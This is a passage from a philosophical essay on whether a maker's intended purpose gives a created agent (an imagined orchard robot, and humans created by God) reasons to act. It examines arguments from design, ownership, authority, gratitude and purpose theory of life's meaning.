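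Alvin Plantinga's well-known theory of warrant is one on which design does affect whether we meet a standard people care about, though the standard applies to belief rather than action. Warrant is what turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. Roughly, Plantinga thought that a belief has warrant when it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the sort of environment they were meant for, according to a design plan that aims at truth and is good at achieving it. A "design plan" needn't by definition involve a conscious designer, since we speak of how a heart is supposed to work without settling where hearts came from. But Plantinga argued that nobody has explained proper function without a designer, and he took this to support belief in God.

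If design can help to make a belief knowledge, a defender of the Intended Purpose Thesis may ask why it shouldn't help to make a consideration a reason. The usual objection to Plantinga uses a case that Donald Davidson invented for a different purpose. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. The robot in the scrapyard is a later version of this case. Suppose Swampman opens his eyes and sees a heron. His eyes and brain work exactly as Davidson's did, but they have no design plan, because nobody designed him and he didn't evolve. On Plantinga's theory, he therefore doesn't know that there is a heron there. Most people find that very hard to believe, and they conclude that knowledge depends on whether his faculties are reliable, not on their history.

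A defender of Plantinga can insist that Swampman lacks knowledge. She might also appeal to Davidson, who doubted that Swampman would have any thoughts, at least until he had been around for a while. If he has no beliefs, he has no beliefs that lack warrant. These replies have some force, since we have no experience of such creatures and our judgments about them may be unreliable. But the case shows that an appeal to history needs a separate defence in each area, because it's much easier to accept that a duplicate of you doesn't owe your debts than that he can't see a bird.

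Even if Plantinga is right about Swampman, we can conclude less about the orchard robot from the comparison than it seems. His theory is about whether a belief is in good order, much as Vaesen's is about whether an adder is. It doesn't imply that anyone has a reason to do what a designer wanted. Nor does every design plan confer warrant. A very sick man might believe he will recover because one of his faculties is designed to keep him cheerful and the belief helps him hold on. The faculty is working as it should, but his belief has no warrant because the plan isn't aimed at truth. The same would be true of a robot whose makers had wired it to believe, regardless of the evidence, that it has a reason to prune.

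## Authority, ownership and gratitude towards a maker

So far, the orchard robot's makers have mattered only because they had a plan for it. But they also built the robot, from steel they had paid for. They may want to give it orders, and if being a robot is good in any way, the robot has them to thank for it. People have long appealed to facts like these to explain what we owe to God. If such facts gave the robot a reason, that reason would be derivative, and the makers' intention would at most determine what the robot had reason to do.

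### Locke on workmanship

John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government*, argues that God owns us because God made us. He is discussing what people may do to each other where there is no government, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever makes something owns it.
2. God made human beings.
3. So human beings are God's property.
4. Nobody may destroy what belongs to someone else without the owner's permission.
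5. So nobody may kill himself or anyone else just because he wants to.

Locke adds that God sent us into the world "by his order, and about his business", which sounds much like the Intended Purpose Thesis. But the only duties he draws from this here are to keep ourselves alive and, where we can, to protect other people.

Locke's opponent, Sir Robert Filmer, defended absolute monarchy by tracing the power of kings to the power of fathers, beginning with Adam. Locke's premise that makers own what they make seems to prove Filmer right about fathers, if fathers make their children. Locke replies that they don't. To make a living creature, you would have to design its parts, suit them to their uses and put life into the whole. No father can do this, and even anatomists admit that they don't know what many of the parts are for. Locke adds that most fathers aren't thinking about having a child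 when they conceive one. And if contributing to a child did give someone a claim, the mother's would be at least as good, since she feeds the child from her own body for months. He concludes that parents should look after their children as God's workmanship and answer to God for how they do it.

This reply works less well for engineers. The workshop designed each of the robot's parts to suit its use, so it passes the test that fathers fail. (Developers who train an AI system without knowing how it works inside are more like Locke's fathers.) A couple who designed their daughter gene by gene, knowing exactly what each gene did, would also pass the test, but hardly anyone would say that they owned her. So Locke seems to have given the wrong explanation of why parents don't own their children. A better one would mention something about the child.

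Locke argues that each of us owns his own person, and therefore his labour, and therefore the previously unowned things he works on. If people own what they make because they own themselves, it would be odd if making another person meant owning them. Susan Moller Okin pressed this point against Robert Nozick's modern version of the theory, which she thought implied that mothers own their children. The obvious repair is that anything able to direct its own life owns itself, whoever made it. The robot can do that, so on this view the workshop stopped owning it when it became an agent.

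A follower of Locke might answer that we own ourselves only in relation to other people, and that God may still own us. In the same way, a tenant can keep the neighbours out of a house that belongs to her landlord. This answer makes Locke consistent. But to apply it to the robot, we would have to assume that making an agent gives the maker a stronger claim to it than the agent has to itself, which is the point in dispute.

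The workshop paid for the steel, so perhaps the robot owes it the price of its parts, even though the robot never ordered them. Similarly, a hospital that fits you with a pacemaker and forgets to charge you can send a bill later, but it can't take the pacemaker back. The robot could pay its debt by selling proofs, and it would then owe the workshop nothing more.

Suppose the workshop does own the robot. Hadsell (2024) points out in *Divine authority as divine parenthood* that owning something doesn't give you authority over it. If I am God's property, then nobody may take me from God or stop God from doing as he likes with me, but we would need another principle to show that I must obey him. Similarly, the robot would have a reason, owed to its owners, not to damage itself or wander off. Perhaps it also shouldn't resist if they took hold of its arm and pruned a tree with it. But it could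 respect all of this and still sit idle all year, so being owned wouldn't by itself give it a reason to prune trees.

### Whether a creator may give orders

Employers give orders to people they don't own, so perhaps a maker could have authority over an agent it made without owning it. Practical authority is the power to give people reasons to act by telling them what to do. The order itself has to be at least part of the reason, so threats don't count.

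The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne (2008), in *God and Morality*, argues that God would have such authority over us:

1. Within limits, people ought to please the benefactors on whom their existence depends by obeying their commands.
2. If there is a God, we depend on him for our existence, and for everything that other benefactors give us.
3. So if God commands us to do something, within those limits, we ought to do it.

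He supports the first premise with more familiar cases. Parents can tell a child to do the washing-up or help a neighbour with her shopping, which gives the child a duty she didn't have before. A reasonably just state can likewise create a duty to pay taxes. God's commands would also create new duties. Sunday is no better than Tuesday for worshipping together, but we would have a duty to meet on Sundays if God told us to.

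A maker's authority has limits. Neither God nor a parent can make it a duty to do something wrong, and parents can't order their children to serve them day and night. Swinburne thinks that God's rights are much wider than a parent's but still limited, because God gave up some of his right to control people's lives when he chose to create free and rational beings. A workshop that chose to build a robot capable of thinking for itself would presumably have given up at least as much of its right to control the robot.

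Swinburne grants the parental right only to parents who nurture their children, not to merely biological parents, so on his account bringing someone into existence isn't enough. To have authority over the robot, the workshop would also need to keep it charged and repaired, and someone else who did that might acquire the authority instead. The workshop would also have to issue a command, and drawings in a drawer don't count as one.

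Swinburne (2008), in *What Difference Does God Make to Morality?*, comes closer to giving a reason to do what a maker wants even without a command. He says that if God made me from nothing, I owe him an enormous debt, and so have a greater obligation to care for the other people he has made, because a perfectly good creator would want me to. This reason depends on the debt and on God's perfect goodness, and the workshop has a weaker claim to both.

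In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), Mark Murphy rejects the inference from creation to authority. He accepts the compliance thesis, that we would always have decisive reason to do what God commands, but denies the authority thesis, that God's commands give all of us those reasons. God's knowledge and goodness might guarantee that we already have reason to do whatever he commands, without giving him any authority.

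Murphy thinks the appeals to property and gratitude fail too. Pruss (2007) sets out a mistake that Murphy finds in several such arguments. The mistake is to infer that we must all obey God from the premises that we ought to be grateful to him and that anyone who is grateful to him must obey him. A surgeon might have a duty to remove a tumour, and a duty to stitch the wound if she does. If she never operates, she is at fault for leaving the tumour, but not also for failing to stitch. Likewise, an ungrateful person is at fault for lacking gratitude, but it doesn't follow that he is also guilty of disobedience.

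Murphy himself holds that God has authority only over those who accept it, just as a sergeant's orders don't bind you until you join the army. We have excellent reasons to submit to God, but his commands bind us as commands only once we have let his decisions take the place of our own. The robot could accept the workshop's authority in the same way, but it could also accept the authority of the orchard down the road, which had no part in making it.

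Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, doubts that a private decision to obey someone is enough to give them authority. Suppose he decides to wear whatever the television weather forecaster recommends, but ignores her when she recommends a parka and a wool hat on a hot day. She can call him inconsistent, but so can anyone else who knew of his decision. A sergeant, by contrast, can hold her troops to account. So for the workshop to gain authority by the robot's consent, they would need something like an agreement.

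Dodsworth thinks a Christian should submit to God out of love, and Pruss develops a similar idea. He argues that loving someone partly consists in giving weight to their goals, including goals that matter only because that person chose them. If a friend has adopted vegetarianism as an ideal, you have a reason to cook him something without meat even if you think eating meat is fine. So if we have a duty to love God, and God wills that we do something, we have a reason to do it. This argument avoids the problem in the surgeon's case, because giving weight to God's goals is part of loving him, not a further duty that comes after it.

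Unlike property or obedience, love would give the robot a reason to pursue the very thing its makers wanted. If they wanted this robot in particular to tend the trees, it would have a reason that a passer-by lacked. But they could just as well have wanted the passer-by to do it. The reason would also disappear if they lost interest in the orchard, whatever they had intended when they built the robot. And the robot has this reason only if it has a duty to love them. Pruss thinks we ought to love everyone, but he adds that one human being's chosen goals don't override another's.

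Hadsell accepts most of Murphy's criticisms and offers a different basis for authority. Following Kant, he thinks that parents who bring a child into the world without her consent acquire a duty to see that her life goes well, much as a careless driver acquires duties to someone he injures. Parents can't fulfill this duty without the right to tell her what to eat and when to see a doctor, so they have that right. Hadsell thinks that God, as a cause of everyone's existence, has a duty to enter into a relationship with us, that this requires making us holy, and that God needs authority over us to do it.

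This argument derives authority from making without relying on consent, but the authority covers only what the maker needs for the task. On Hadsell's view, God could rightfully command only what was aimed at making us holy, and Hadsell uses this limit to rule out commands to do something vile. By the same principle, the workshop could tell the robot to come in out of the rain or have its joints oiled, but not to prune for the sake of the workshop's profits. If parents conceived a daughter to save her brother, their authority over her is for her benefit, so it doesn't obviously extend to the purpose they conceived her for.

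Swan, in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, objects that parental authority fades as the child grows up. Parents can still worry about a grown son's finances and plead with him, but they can no longer oblige him to be home by nine. Hadsell replies to this sort of objection that the parental task may last a lifetime. Swan answers that parents can keep this responsibility without keeping the right to rule, and he thinks God's authority over adults comes from covenants. At Sinai, the Israelites heard the terms and agreed to them, and later generations renewed the agreement. Swan seems to be right about parental authority, at least in the robot's case. The robot could weigh reasons from the day the workshop switched it on, so it never had the childhood that would have justified such authority.

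### When following the purpose would help

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), starts from what authority can do for the people under it. According to his normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably do better at acting on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require. Raz also holds that an authority should base its directives on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. (He thinks such directives do more than add a reason to the scales, but how they combine with other reasons can wait.)

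Suppose the orchard has some plum trees, which the robot agrees are worth keeping. Plum trees pruned in winter may catch silver leaf, a fungal disease, so the workshop tells the robot to wait until summer. The robot would lose one tree in ten if it relied on its own judgment and one in fifty if it followed the workshop's instructions. On Raz's thesis, that is a good case for the workshop's authority over when to prune plums.

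The workshop can help the robot act better on a reason to look after the trees only if the robot already has that reason. Its ability to help therefore doesn't support a claim to authority over whether the robot should prune plums.

Knowing its *purpose* could sometimes help the robot in the same way. Suppose it could usefully tend the orchard, repair the sea wall or teach geometry. It has reason to do whichever would do the most good, but it has only just been switched on and doesn't know what it is best at. Its makers do know, because they designed its arm. If they took care to make it suitable for orchards, it will probably do more good by tending the orchard than by guessing.

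This requires the makers to have chosen the purpose with the robot's reasons in view. If they chose it to pay off their debts, the plan is a guide to paying those debts rather than to what the robot has reason to do. The same problem arises for the saviour sibling, whose parents were thinking of her brother's reasons to live rather than what she would have reason to do at twenty. An all-knowing God who loved us would be a much better guide than either the robot's makers or the parents, so Raz's thesis fits the religious case best.

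The guidance is also temporary. After ten seasons the robot may know more than anyone in the workshop about plums and about its own abilities. If so, the workshop has no authority over the pruning under Raz's thesis, which also explains why parents have less and less say over a child who is learning to judge for herself.

Some philosophers, notably Stephen Darwall, deny that Raz's thesis describes authority. Hadsell borrows one of Darwall's points about a personal trainer whose regime would transform your life. You would be wise to do as he says, but he isn't entitled to demand press-ups until you sign up. Dodsworth makes a similar point about his car mechanic, whose advice he mostly takes, though he occasionally puts off a repair. If these critics are right, Raz has explained when it is sensible to follow someone, but not what we owe them. Even if Raz is right, a robot that ignored good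 advice and killed a plum tree would chiefly have failed to act on its own reasons for looking after the tree.

### Gratitude for being made

Gratitude does seem to be something the robot could owe to its makers, and it doesn't require them to have issued any orders. The argument might go like this:

1. The makers benefited the robot by making it.
2. Someone who receives such a benefit owes the giver gratitude.
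3. The robot would show its gratitude by doing what the makers made it to do.
4. So the robot has a reason to do what the makers made it to do.

A benefit usually leaves you better off than you would otherwise have been. But if the workshop hadn't built the robot, the robot wouldn't have existed, so it wouldn't have been worse off. Derek Parfit suggested that causing someone to exist can be good for them even if it isn't *better* for them than never existing. That may be enough for gratitude, if the life is good. Satta, in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?*, argues that existence isn't always a good, because it could be rational to prefer never existing to a life full of misery. Swinburne avoids some of the difficulty by not relying on existence alone. He thinks God also keeps us in existence from moment to moment and gives us knowledge, power and friends.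 The robot might be grateful in the same way for its battery and its geometry, if it enjoys having them.

The second premise depends on why the makers made the agent. If a man pulls you out of a river because he cares whether you drown, you owe him a great deal. If he does it to win a bet, you may be glad, but it is less clear that you owe him more than a polite thank-you. The workshop built the robot to get apples. This is awkward for the argument, because the more fully the makers' own purposes explain why they made an agent, the less making it looks like a kindness to the agent. Parents who conceive a child to save her brother usually want her for her own sake as well, and she can be grateful for that. God, on the usual view, needs nothing from us, so his gift would not raise this problem.

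Even when gratitude is due, it rarely determines exactly what you should do. In Murphy's example, a friend saves your life. Gratitude might require you to give her your baseball card collection, but the cards aren't hers until you hand them over. Murphy does think gratitude requires us to be willing to benefit those who have benefited us, and he suggests that obedience is the one thing we could give God that God wouldn't otherwise have. Dodsworth doubts even this principle. If he helps an overwhelmed friend move house, he wants her to feel less burdened and expects only that she be thankful. He'd be dismayed if she felt she had to make it up to him.

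The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* notes that only a handful of contemporary philosophers have tried to work out a theory of what one owes one's parents. One of them, Jane English, asked in a well-known article what grown children owe their parents, and answered "nothing". She thought "owe" was the wrong word for what children should do for their parents. If a neighbour you hardly know takes in your post at your request, you owe her a similar favour. Friends, however, help each other because they are friends, according to what each needs and can manage, and their duties end if the friendship does. A child hasn't asked for her parents' sacrifices, or to exist, and English thought that such sacrifices tend to produce a friendship rather than a debt.

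Simon Keller thinks neither gratitude nor friendship explains what we owe our parents. Futility Closet's *Filial Duty* (2022) summarises some of his objections. You seem to have duties to your mother even if you were easy to raise, though we normally think that gratitude varies with how much the giver gave up. You can't drop a parent as you can a friend, and you may feel obliged to provide your parents with medical care that you'd never feel you owed a friend. Keller's own theory appeals to special goods, which parents and children can get only from each other, such as the pleasure a father takes in hearing how his daughter is getting on. He thinks an adult child should provide these goods because nobody else can. In *A Theory of Filial Obligations*, Welch (2012) combines special goods with gratitude, arguing that a grown child who meets her parents' needs expresses gratitude for the special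 goods they gave her.

None of these theories gives much support to the third premise. A couple might have a daughter so that someone will take over the family dental practice. Welch's theory implies that she should look after them when they are old and frail, Keller's that she should call them, and English's that she should do whatever the friendship calls for. She may have to do a good deal for them, but it doesn't follow that she has to take over the practice.

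The orchard robot is in the same position. If its makers are going hungry, gratitude may well give it a reason to grow some apples. If their roof is leaking, gratitude gives it a reason to mend the roof, which it wasn't built to do. The robot would owe its makers this help, but it could choose how to give it. Pruning would be a particularly good way if the makers had devoted themselves to the orchard and would love to see it thrive. But the robot would have a similar reason to prune if anyone else who cared about trees had been kind to it.

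### What makers owe

On Hadsell's view, the maker acquires duties first, and authority only as a means of carrying them out. Murphy denies that creating someone gives God any such duties. In a later book, *God's Own Ethics* (2017), he says that the relation between creator and creature is merely causal, unlike promising, where a person takes on the rules of the practice by making a promise. He adds that creator and creature aren't equals, as he thinks parent and child are. He compares God to an artist, who needn't treat her own painting as more important than an equally good one by somebody else. *God Is Not Best-Acting* continues to defend the more general claim that the norms of morality don't apply to God, a defence that human makers could hardly use.

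Satta replies with a thought experiment in which you take a job as Game Master, running a closed world where people must live for several years. They don't volunteer, and have never heard of the place before they arrive. The default settings include hardships that do nobody any good, and it seems clear that you should remove them, since you could do so with virtually no effort. Satta infers that if you put someone into wholly new circumstances without their consent, and could promote their welfare with virtually no sacrifice, you are obliged to do so, at least until their life is worth living.

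The players in this story had lives before you conscripted them, and created beings didn't, so Satta changes the case. Now you choose your players from a catalogue, and engineers bring them into existence as adults. Your predecessor has left the settings so that most players will soon catch a painful, wasting disease and tornadoes will knock down whatever they build. You didn't choose these settings and don't want to hurt anyone, but you would still be wrong not to bother changing them. Satta finds that making you an immortal being who has never met a human doesn't reduce the obligation, which is a good answer to Murphy's point about equals. The comparison with the artist is even weaker, because a painting can't suffer.

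Satta's principle is deliberately modest. It leaves open what a maker must do when helping would be a burden. Repairing robots costs money, for example, and if helping the players caused you agony, you might not have to do it. This exception never applies to an omnipotent creator, but it often applies to a workshop or a parent. Still, most people think that parents must accept considerable burdens, so Satta is probably right to suspect that stronger principles are true.

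If makers do have such duties, failing in them may weaken the makers' own claims. Suppose the workshop switches the robot on, leaves it outside to rust, and complains five years later about the state of the trees. On Hadsell's account, the workshop's authority was for the robot's care, so it can hardly rely on that authority while it neglects the robot. The same seems to follow from Swinburne's restriction to parents who nurture their children. Ownership depends less on good behaviour. A man who starves his dog still owns it until somebody takes it away, which is perhaps another reason to doubt that ownership is the right model for agents.

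Gratitude is harder to judge. If your father pulled you out of a river when you were three and beat you until you were sixteen, you may still owe him something for the rescue, although the beatings might outweigh it. But if you were supposed to be grateful for your life as a whole, and he made that life miserable, then he has removed the benefit and there may be no debt left to outweigh.

Gratitude towards makers who do their duty raises a different difficulty. If the workshop owed the robot a dry shed and a working battery, it was only meeting an obligation by providing them, and we don't usually feel indebted to people for meeting their obligations. We do thank nurses and parents for doing their duty, especially when they do it warmly, but then we're mostly thanking them for the warmth. The workshop didn't owe it to the robot to build it, since the robot didn't exist yet, but it built the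 robot for the sake of the apples. The clearest cause for gratitude would be something the workshop neither owed the robot nor did for the apples, such as giving it a taste for geometry. Giving up geometry to prune would be a strange way for the robot to show gratitude for that.

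## God's purpose and the meaning of life

People who believe that God made them for a purpose hope this means their lives have a point, and don't usually think of the purpose as a debt. Philosophers have long argued about whether fulfilling God's purpose would make a life meaningful. They much less often discuss the separate question of whether the purpose would also give anyone a reason to act.

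### Sartre's paper-knife

In a 1945 lecture in Paris, which Bering (2010) quotes in *The nonexistent purpose of people*, Jean-Paul Sartre compared the God of tradition to a craftsman making a paper-knife. The craftsman follows a formula and knows what he is making before he makes it. On this view, God likewise had a conception of human beings and their purpose before making them, and each of us is an example of that conception. Sartre believed that there was no God, and therefore that we exist first and then decide what to be.

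If purposes of this kind come only from makers, and nobody made us, then we have no such purpose. An atheist could accept this argument of Sartre's and still think that if there had been a God with a plan, we would have had good reason to go along with it. Sartre did say in the same lecture that God's existence would make no difference, and that only his own theory was compatible with human dignity. But his paper-knife example doesn't support these further claims enough, because a person made by God, unlike a paper-knife, could wonder whether to do what their maker intended.

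Sartre himself found the idea of a creator hard to give up. Late in life he told Simone de Beauvoir that he often thought of himself as "a being that was expected, prefigured, called forth". He considered this an illusion, and Bering thinks most of us are prone to it. In studies he describes, psychologists asked seven- and eight-year-olds why mountains exist, and most chose "to give animals a place to climb" over an explanation about volcanoes. If we so readily see purposes where there are none, feeling that we exist for a purpose is poor evidence that we do.

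Bering also thinks it is a mistake to infer that we ought to act in a certain way because we are made to. He connects this inference with the naturalistic fallacy, the error of concluding that something is good because it is natural. This is a fair criticism of someone who says we should have children because evolution equipped us to. But it doesn't address the religious case, since a believer starts from what a good God wanted, not from what is natural.

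### Meaning and reasons

In *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2000) gave the traditional religious view its working definition. He calls it *purpose theory* and takes it to claim that a life is meaningful in so far as it fulfils a purpose God has assigned to it. By a meaningful life he means, roughly, one that has something in it worthy of great esteem.

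Purpose theory doesn't imply that God exists. An atheist could hold it and conclude that all our lives are meaningless. It also doesn't imply that God's existence would make every life meaningful, because people have to fulfil God's purpose, and most defenders add that they must do so freely. The theory is neutral about where morality comes from, since God could want us to live by moral standards that don't depend on his will.

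What you have reason to do can differ from what gives your life meaning. You have a reason to return a library book, but returning it won't make your life meaningful. Conversely, suppose a monk spends thirty years copying a dull chronicle, and centuries later it turns out to be the only record of a lost language. His work may have given his life a meaning, even though nothing he knew gave him a reason to aim at it.

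If everyone has some reason to make their own life more meaningful, purpose theory implies that each of us has a reason to fulfil any purpose God has for us. But this reason would derive from the value of a meaningful life, and anything else that made our lives more meaningful would give us the same sort of reason. This reason also wouldn't extend to other makers' purposes, because nobody thinks that a robot earns great esteem just by doing what its maker intended.

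Some critics say purpose theory is no use unless it specifies God's purpose. Metz replies that utilitarianism is a serious moral theory even though it is extremely hard to know which action will have the best results. That seems a good reply if we want to know what meaning consists in, but it is less satisfying if we want to know what to do, because a reason nobody could ever discover wouldn't help anyone decide.

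### Food for travellers

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick imagined that the cosmic role of human beings was to be food for intergalactic travellers. He thought this role wouldn't give our lives the kind of meaning we want, even if the travellers enjoyed the meal.

So fulfilling an assigned purpose isn't enough for a meaningful life, though some assigned purposes might still make a life meaningful. A purpose theorist can say that the purpose must be good, but she then has to explain why it also matters that God assigned it.

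Nozick's case combines a dreadful purpose with a dreadful maker, since a God who farmed people for passing travellers wouldn't be kind. To separate them, suppose that a kind God made you for the harmless purpose of counting the pebbles on a beach, and that the count will never interest or help anybody, including God. Counting the pebbles doesn't seem to make your life meaningful, so the maker's goodness isn't enough either. A God who was wise as well as kind would probably never choose such a purpose. That makes God's goodness *evidence* that a purpose is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a worthless purpose worth pursuing.

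In *Human nature as God's purpose*, Jacob Affolter (2007) discusses roles of this kind from Nozick's book, such as being food for travellers. He allows that there might be intelligent creatures whose lives got their meaning from such a role, though he can't imagine what their intelligence would be like. He also can't say whether God could assign us the role as a duty. He is right to treat meaning and duty as separate questions. If God made us to feed the travellers, then on the widest version of the Intended Purpose Thesis we would have some reason to let them eat us, however little meaning it gave our lives. A defender of the thesis could treat this reason as either outweighed or disabled, like the reason of the robot built to poison an orchard.

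### Baier's garden party

Kurt Baier had made a more sweeping objection in his 1957 inaugural lecture in Canberra. We don't insult a dog, he said, by remarking that it has no purpose and is neither a sheepdog nor a watchdog. But asking a man in livery at a garden party, "What is your purpose?" treats him, he argued, as a gadget or a slave, as if his own wishes and aims counted for little or nothing. Baier thought purpose theory presents all of us this way, as things God made in his laboratory for a task he chose.

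The objection applies to any purpose God might assign us, even one that was good for us. If it is sound, a morally perfect God couldn't assign anyone a purpose, so purpose theory makes the meaning of life depend on something God couldn't do. Metz therefore considers four suggestions for the exact point at which God would be treating us with disrespect.

One objection is that God would disrespect us by threatening us with hell. Metz answers that a state which punishes criminals because they deserve it also threatens people who are thinking of breaking the law, and that this isn't disrespectful if the laws and punishments are just. But he doesn't think any finite wrong deserves eternal punishment, so he advises purpose theorists to give up the belief in eternal damnation.

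Perhaps it would be exploitative for God to offer us heaven, because we could hardly refuse. Offering a starving woman food in exchange for a kidney would certainly be exploitative, but Metz thinks it is much less clearly exploitative to offer her food in exchange for part-time work in a soup kitchen. If God asks only that we behave morally, the offer of heaven is more like the second offer.

Telling someone what she is for need not be insulting or condescending. Metz imagines God saying that he would like us to be moral but must ask, because he can't make us choose it freely. Similarly, a father could tell his grown-up daughter that he raised her hoping there would be another good person in the world, though she might find this a little solemn.

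The last suggestion concerns the motive for creating someone. Suppose a couple have a child because they want a musician in the family. Metz concedes that this might be disrespectful even if they never push her towards the piano. Baier could explain why by saying that it is always disrespectful to create a rational being for any purpose other than pursuing its own purposes. Metz thinks this principle is too broad. If you create someone partly so that there will be another moral person, you treat her as a means, but not necessarily as *merely* a means. In a later paper, *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, Metz (2013) compares paying a barber to cut your hair with holding a gun to his head. Both customers use the barber to get a haircut, but only the second treats him merely as a means.

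I think these replies refute Baier's general claim, but they don't show that every purpose is acceptable. The musician's parents still look worse than parents who hope their child will be a good person, so both the purpose and how the maker pursues it seem to matter.

Even a sound version of Baier's objection wouldn't show that an assigned purpose gives us no reason to pursue it. If the man in livery was hired to carry the drinks, a guest's rudeness doesn't cancel his reason to carry them. Perhaps God's disrespect would disable the reason that God's purpose would otherwise give us, but that would need a separate argument. Metz recognises that his replies have a corresponding limit. Even if God can assign us a purpose respectfully, it doesn't follow that fulfilling it would give our lives meaning or that we would have a reason to fulfil it.

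### Salles on unfair and restrictive purposes

Sagid Salles (2010), in *O sentido da vida e o propósito de Deus*, doubts that God could avoid disrespecting us by asking politely, since we would still be means to God's ends. He then tries to show that any way of assigning purposes would be objectionable.

Suppose God gives everyone the same purpose, such as being moral and happy. Salles grew up in a reasonably comfortable home with parents who sometimes told him they loved him. Another child is born into a favela where drug traffickers rule and people go hungry. That child might still do better than Salles, but Salles has a head start, like a runner who begins a metre ahead of another. It would be unfair of God to give them the same purpose but such different chances of fulfilling it.

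Salles argues that blaming people rather than God for poverty and violence doesn't answer the objection, because a newborn hasn't caused any of it and some children are born with illnesses that are nobody's fault. He also thinks it wouldn't help if God judged the disadvantaged more leniently, because that would change the verdict on their lives but still leave them with a worse chance of doing what makes a life meaningful.

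Suppose God gives people different purposes, each suited to the person's circumstances. One girl is to be a human rights lawyer, and God arranges for her to have the right family, talents and schooling. She might have preferred another purpose of equal value, but God has made the alternatives harder for her to achieve. Salles regards this as manipulation, and therefore as treating her as a means.

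Metz answers each half of the dilemma. If everyone has the same purpose, he says, meaning could depend on how far each person goes towards it compared with how far she *could* have gone. Someone who made 90 per cent of the progress open to her would have a meaningful life on balance, and someone who made 35 per cent wouldn't, wherever either of them started. Using your own abilities well would be what makes your life meaningful, so measuring people this way isn't lenient, and Metz thinks everyone has an equal chance of using their abilities well.

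But a bad start in life can affect how people use their abilities as well as which abilities they have. A child who has learned that effort gets her nowhere may find it much harder to reach 90 per cent of her potential than a child whose parents encouraged her. Metz could count willingness to try as one of the abilities, so that the first child had less potential to begin with. If he takes this far enough, though, everyone will turn out to have done nearly all they could. The proposal also has an odd result for a brilliant doctor who cures a terrible disease while using only a third of her gifts. Metz says that the proposal shows how God could be fair, but he doesn't claim that it is the best account of meaning.

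Metz replies to the other half of the dilemma that God could give each person several purposes. The talents and upbringing that suit a girl to human rights law might suit her equally well to philosophy, debate coaching or running a charity. Respect for her choices can't require infinitely many options, and if four aren't enough, an all-powerful God can presumably provide more. This seems right, but the more purposes God gives her to choose from, the less God's intention can explain why she should choose one in particular.

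### Whether God could have purposes at all

Another objection to purpose theory is that if God's plan depends on our cooperation, God needs our help and so isn't all-powerful. Metz replies that an all-powerful being needn't be able to do what is logically impossible. Many theologians think God couldn't make us freely choose to be good, because a choice he forced on us wouldn't be free. If they are right, God could be all-powerful and still want something that only we can supply.

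It might still seem irrational to create a universe for the sake of something that may never happen. Metz answers that God might have several aims, some of which are certain to succeed, and that an uncertain aim can be worth the risk if it is valuable enough. We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose a world in which people freely choose well is worth 100, one in which they choose badly is worth −50, and a safe world without free people is worth 20. If *p* is the probability that people choose well, the risky world has the higher expected value when

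100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 20,

which is true when *p* is more than about 47 per cent. So there is nothing irrational in taking such a risk, though whether it would be worthwhile depends on how badly things might go.

The other objection, from Irving Singer, is that we can't make sense of a being outside space and time that has intentions. A believer could avoid this by saying that God exists at every time instead of outside time. Metz thinks that would come at a price, and he develops the point into his own objection to purpose theory:

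1. If only God could make our lives meaningful, this must be because of features that nothing in nature could have.
2. The best candidates are being timeless, unchanging, unlimited and simple, where "simple" means having no parts.
3. A being with these features couldn't have purposes.
4. So if only God could make our lives meaningful, it wouldn't be by giving us a purpose to fulfil.

He supports the first step by arguing that nature could do the other things that people have thought require God. Against the claim that only God could stop our lives from being accidents, he imagines an everlasting universe whose laws made our existence inevitable, and in which we lived on indefinitely, like vampires. Against the claim that only God could give us a part in something vast, he points out that a *Star Trek* crew travelling near the speed of light could carry out a plan on an enormous scale. He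 leaves goodness, power and knowledge off the list in the second step because humans have some of each.

As for the third step, adopting a purpose seems to take time and to change whoever adopts it. If God has one purpose for bees and a better one for us, God's plan seems to have parts. Having one purpose rather than another also looks like a limit. Metz concludes that people who think life would be meaningless without God should look for meaning in worshipping God or in union with him after death. He offers the objection tentatively, as one that purpose theorists need to answer.

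A timeless and simple God may be unable to have purposes, which bears on the Intended Purpose Thesis. If so, nobody made *us* for P, and the first premise of the argument would be false of human beings even if the thesis itself were true. The difficulty doesn't arise for parents or workshops, because they exist in time.

Jason Poettcker (2015), in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*, rejects both main steps of Metz's argument. Humans have some goodness and knowledge, but he says God has them essentially, which nothing in nature does. That might be enough to make God special. He also notes that Metz's later work treats simplicity as valuable only in a *person*, since a subatomic particle could be simple without making anyone's life meaningful. But we ordinarily think of persons as beings who can act for purposes. If God's special value depends on being a person, it is hard to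 see how God could have that value without being able to act for purposes.

Poettcker also denies that timelessness and simplicity exclude purposes. God needn't ever have *adopted* a plan, because the plan could exist eternally in God's mind. And a single act can have many effects without having many parts. In an example Poettcker borrows from Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann, a man turns on a light, wakes the dog and frightens a prowler by flipping a single switch. The example helps explain how God's act could have many effects, but it does less to explain how God could have many aims, since the man may not have known that there was a prowler. Poettcker is more convincing when he says that an unlimited being is one that nothing else constrains. If "unlimited" meant that no description could apply to God, we couldn't describe God as timeless or simple either.

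He then offers a purpose theory of his own. A life is objectively meaningful, he proposes, if and only if:

- a loving, all-knowing and all-powerful God, who is essentially more than one person, intentionally created the one who lives it;
- God gave that person a good, significant and rational purpose that brings lasting satisfaction, namely to live in a loving relationship with God;
- the person freely fulfils it.

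Poettcker says God must be more than one person, as in the Christian Trinity, so that love is part of God's nature even before there is anyone else to love. This is also meant to stop a regress. If your life gets its meaning from a relationship with another being, you can ask what makes that being's existence meaningful. Poettcker answers that the persons of the Trinity already have a meaningful relationship with each other.

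The obvious reply is that people can love us too. Poettcker thinks only God can give anything objective value, because humans change and don't last. He compares our values to banknotes, which would be worthless to aliens who arrived after we had all died. But banknotes suit his argument unusually well, because they have value only if people agree to accept them. If the aliens found one survivor in agony, relieving her pain would be good whether or not anyone had agreed that it was.

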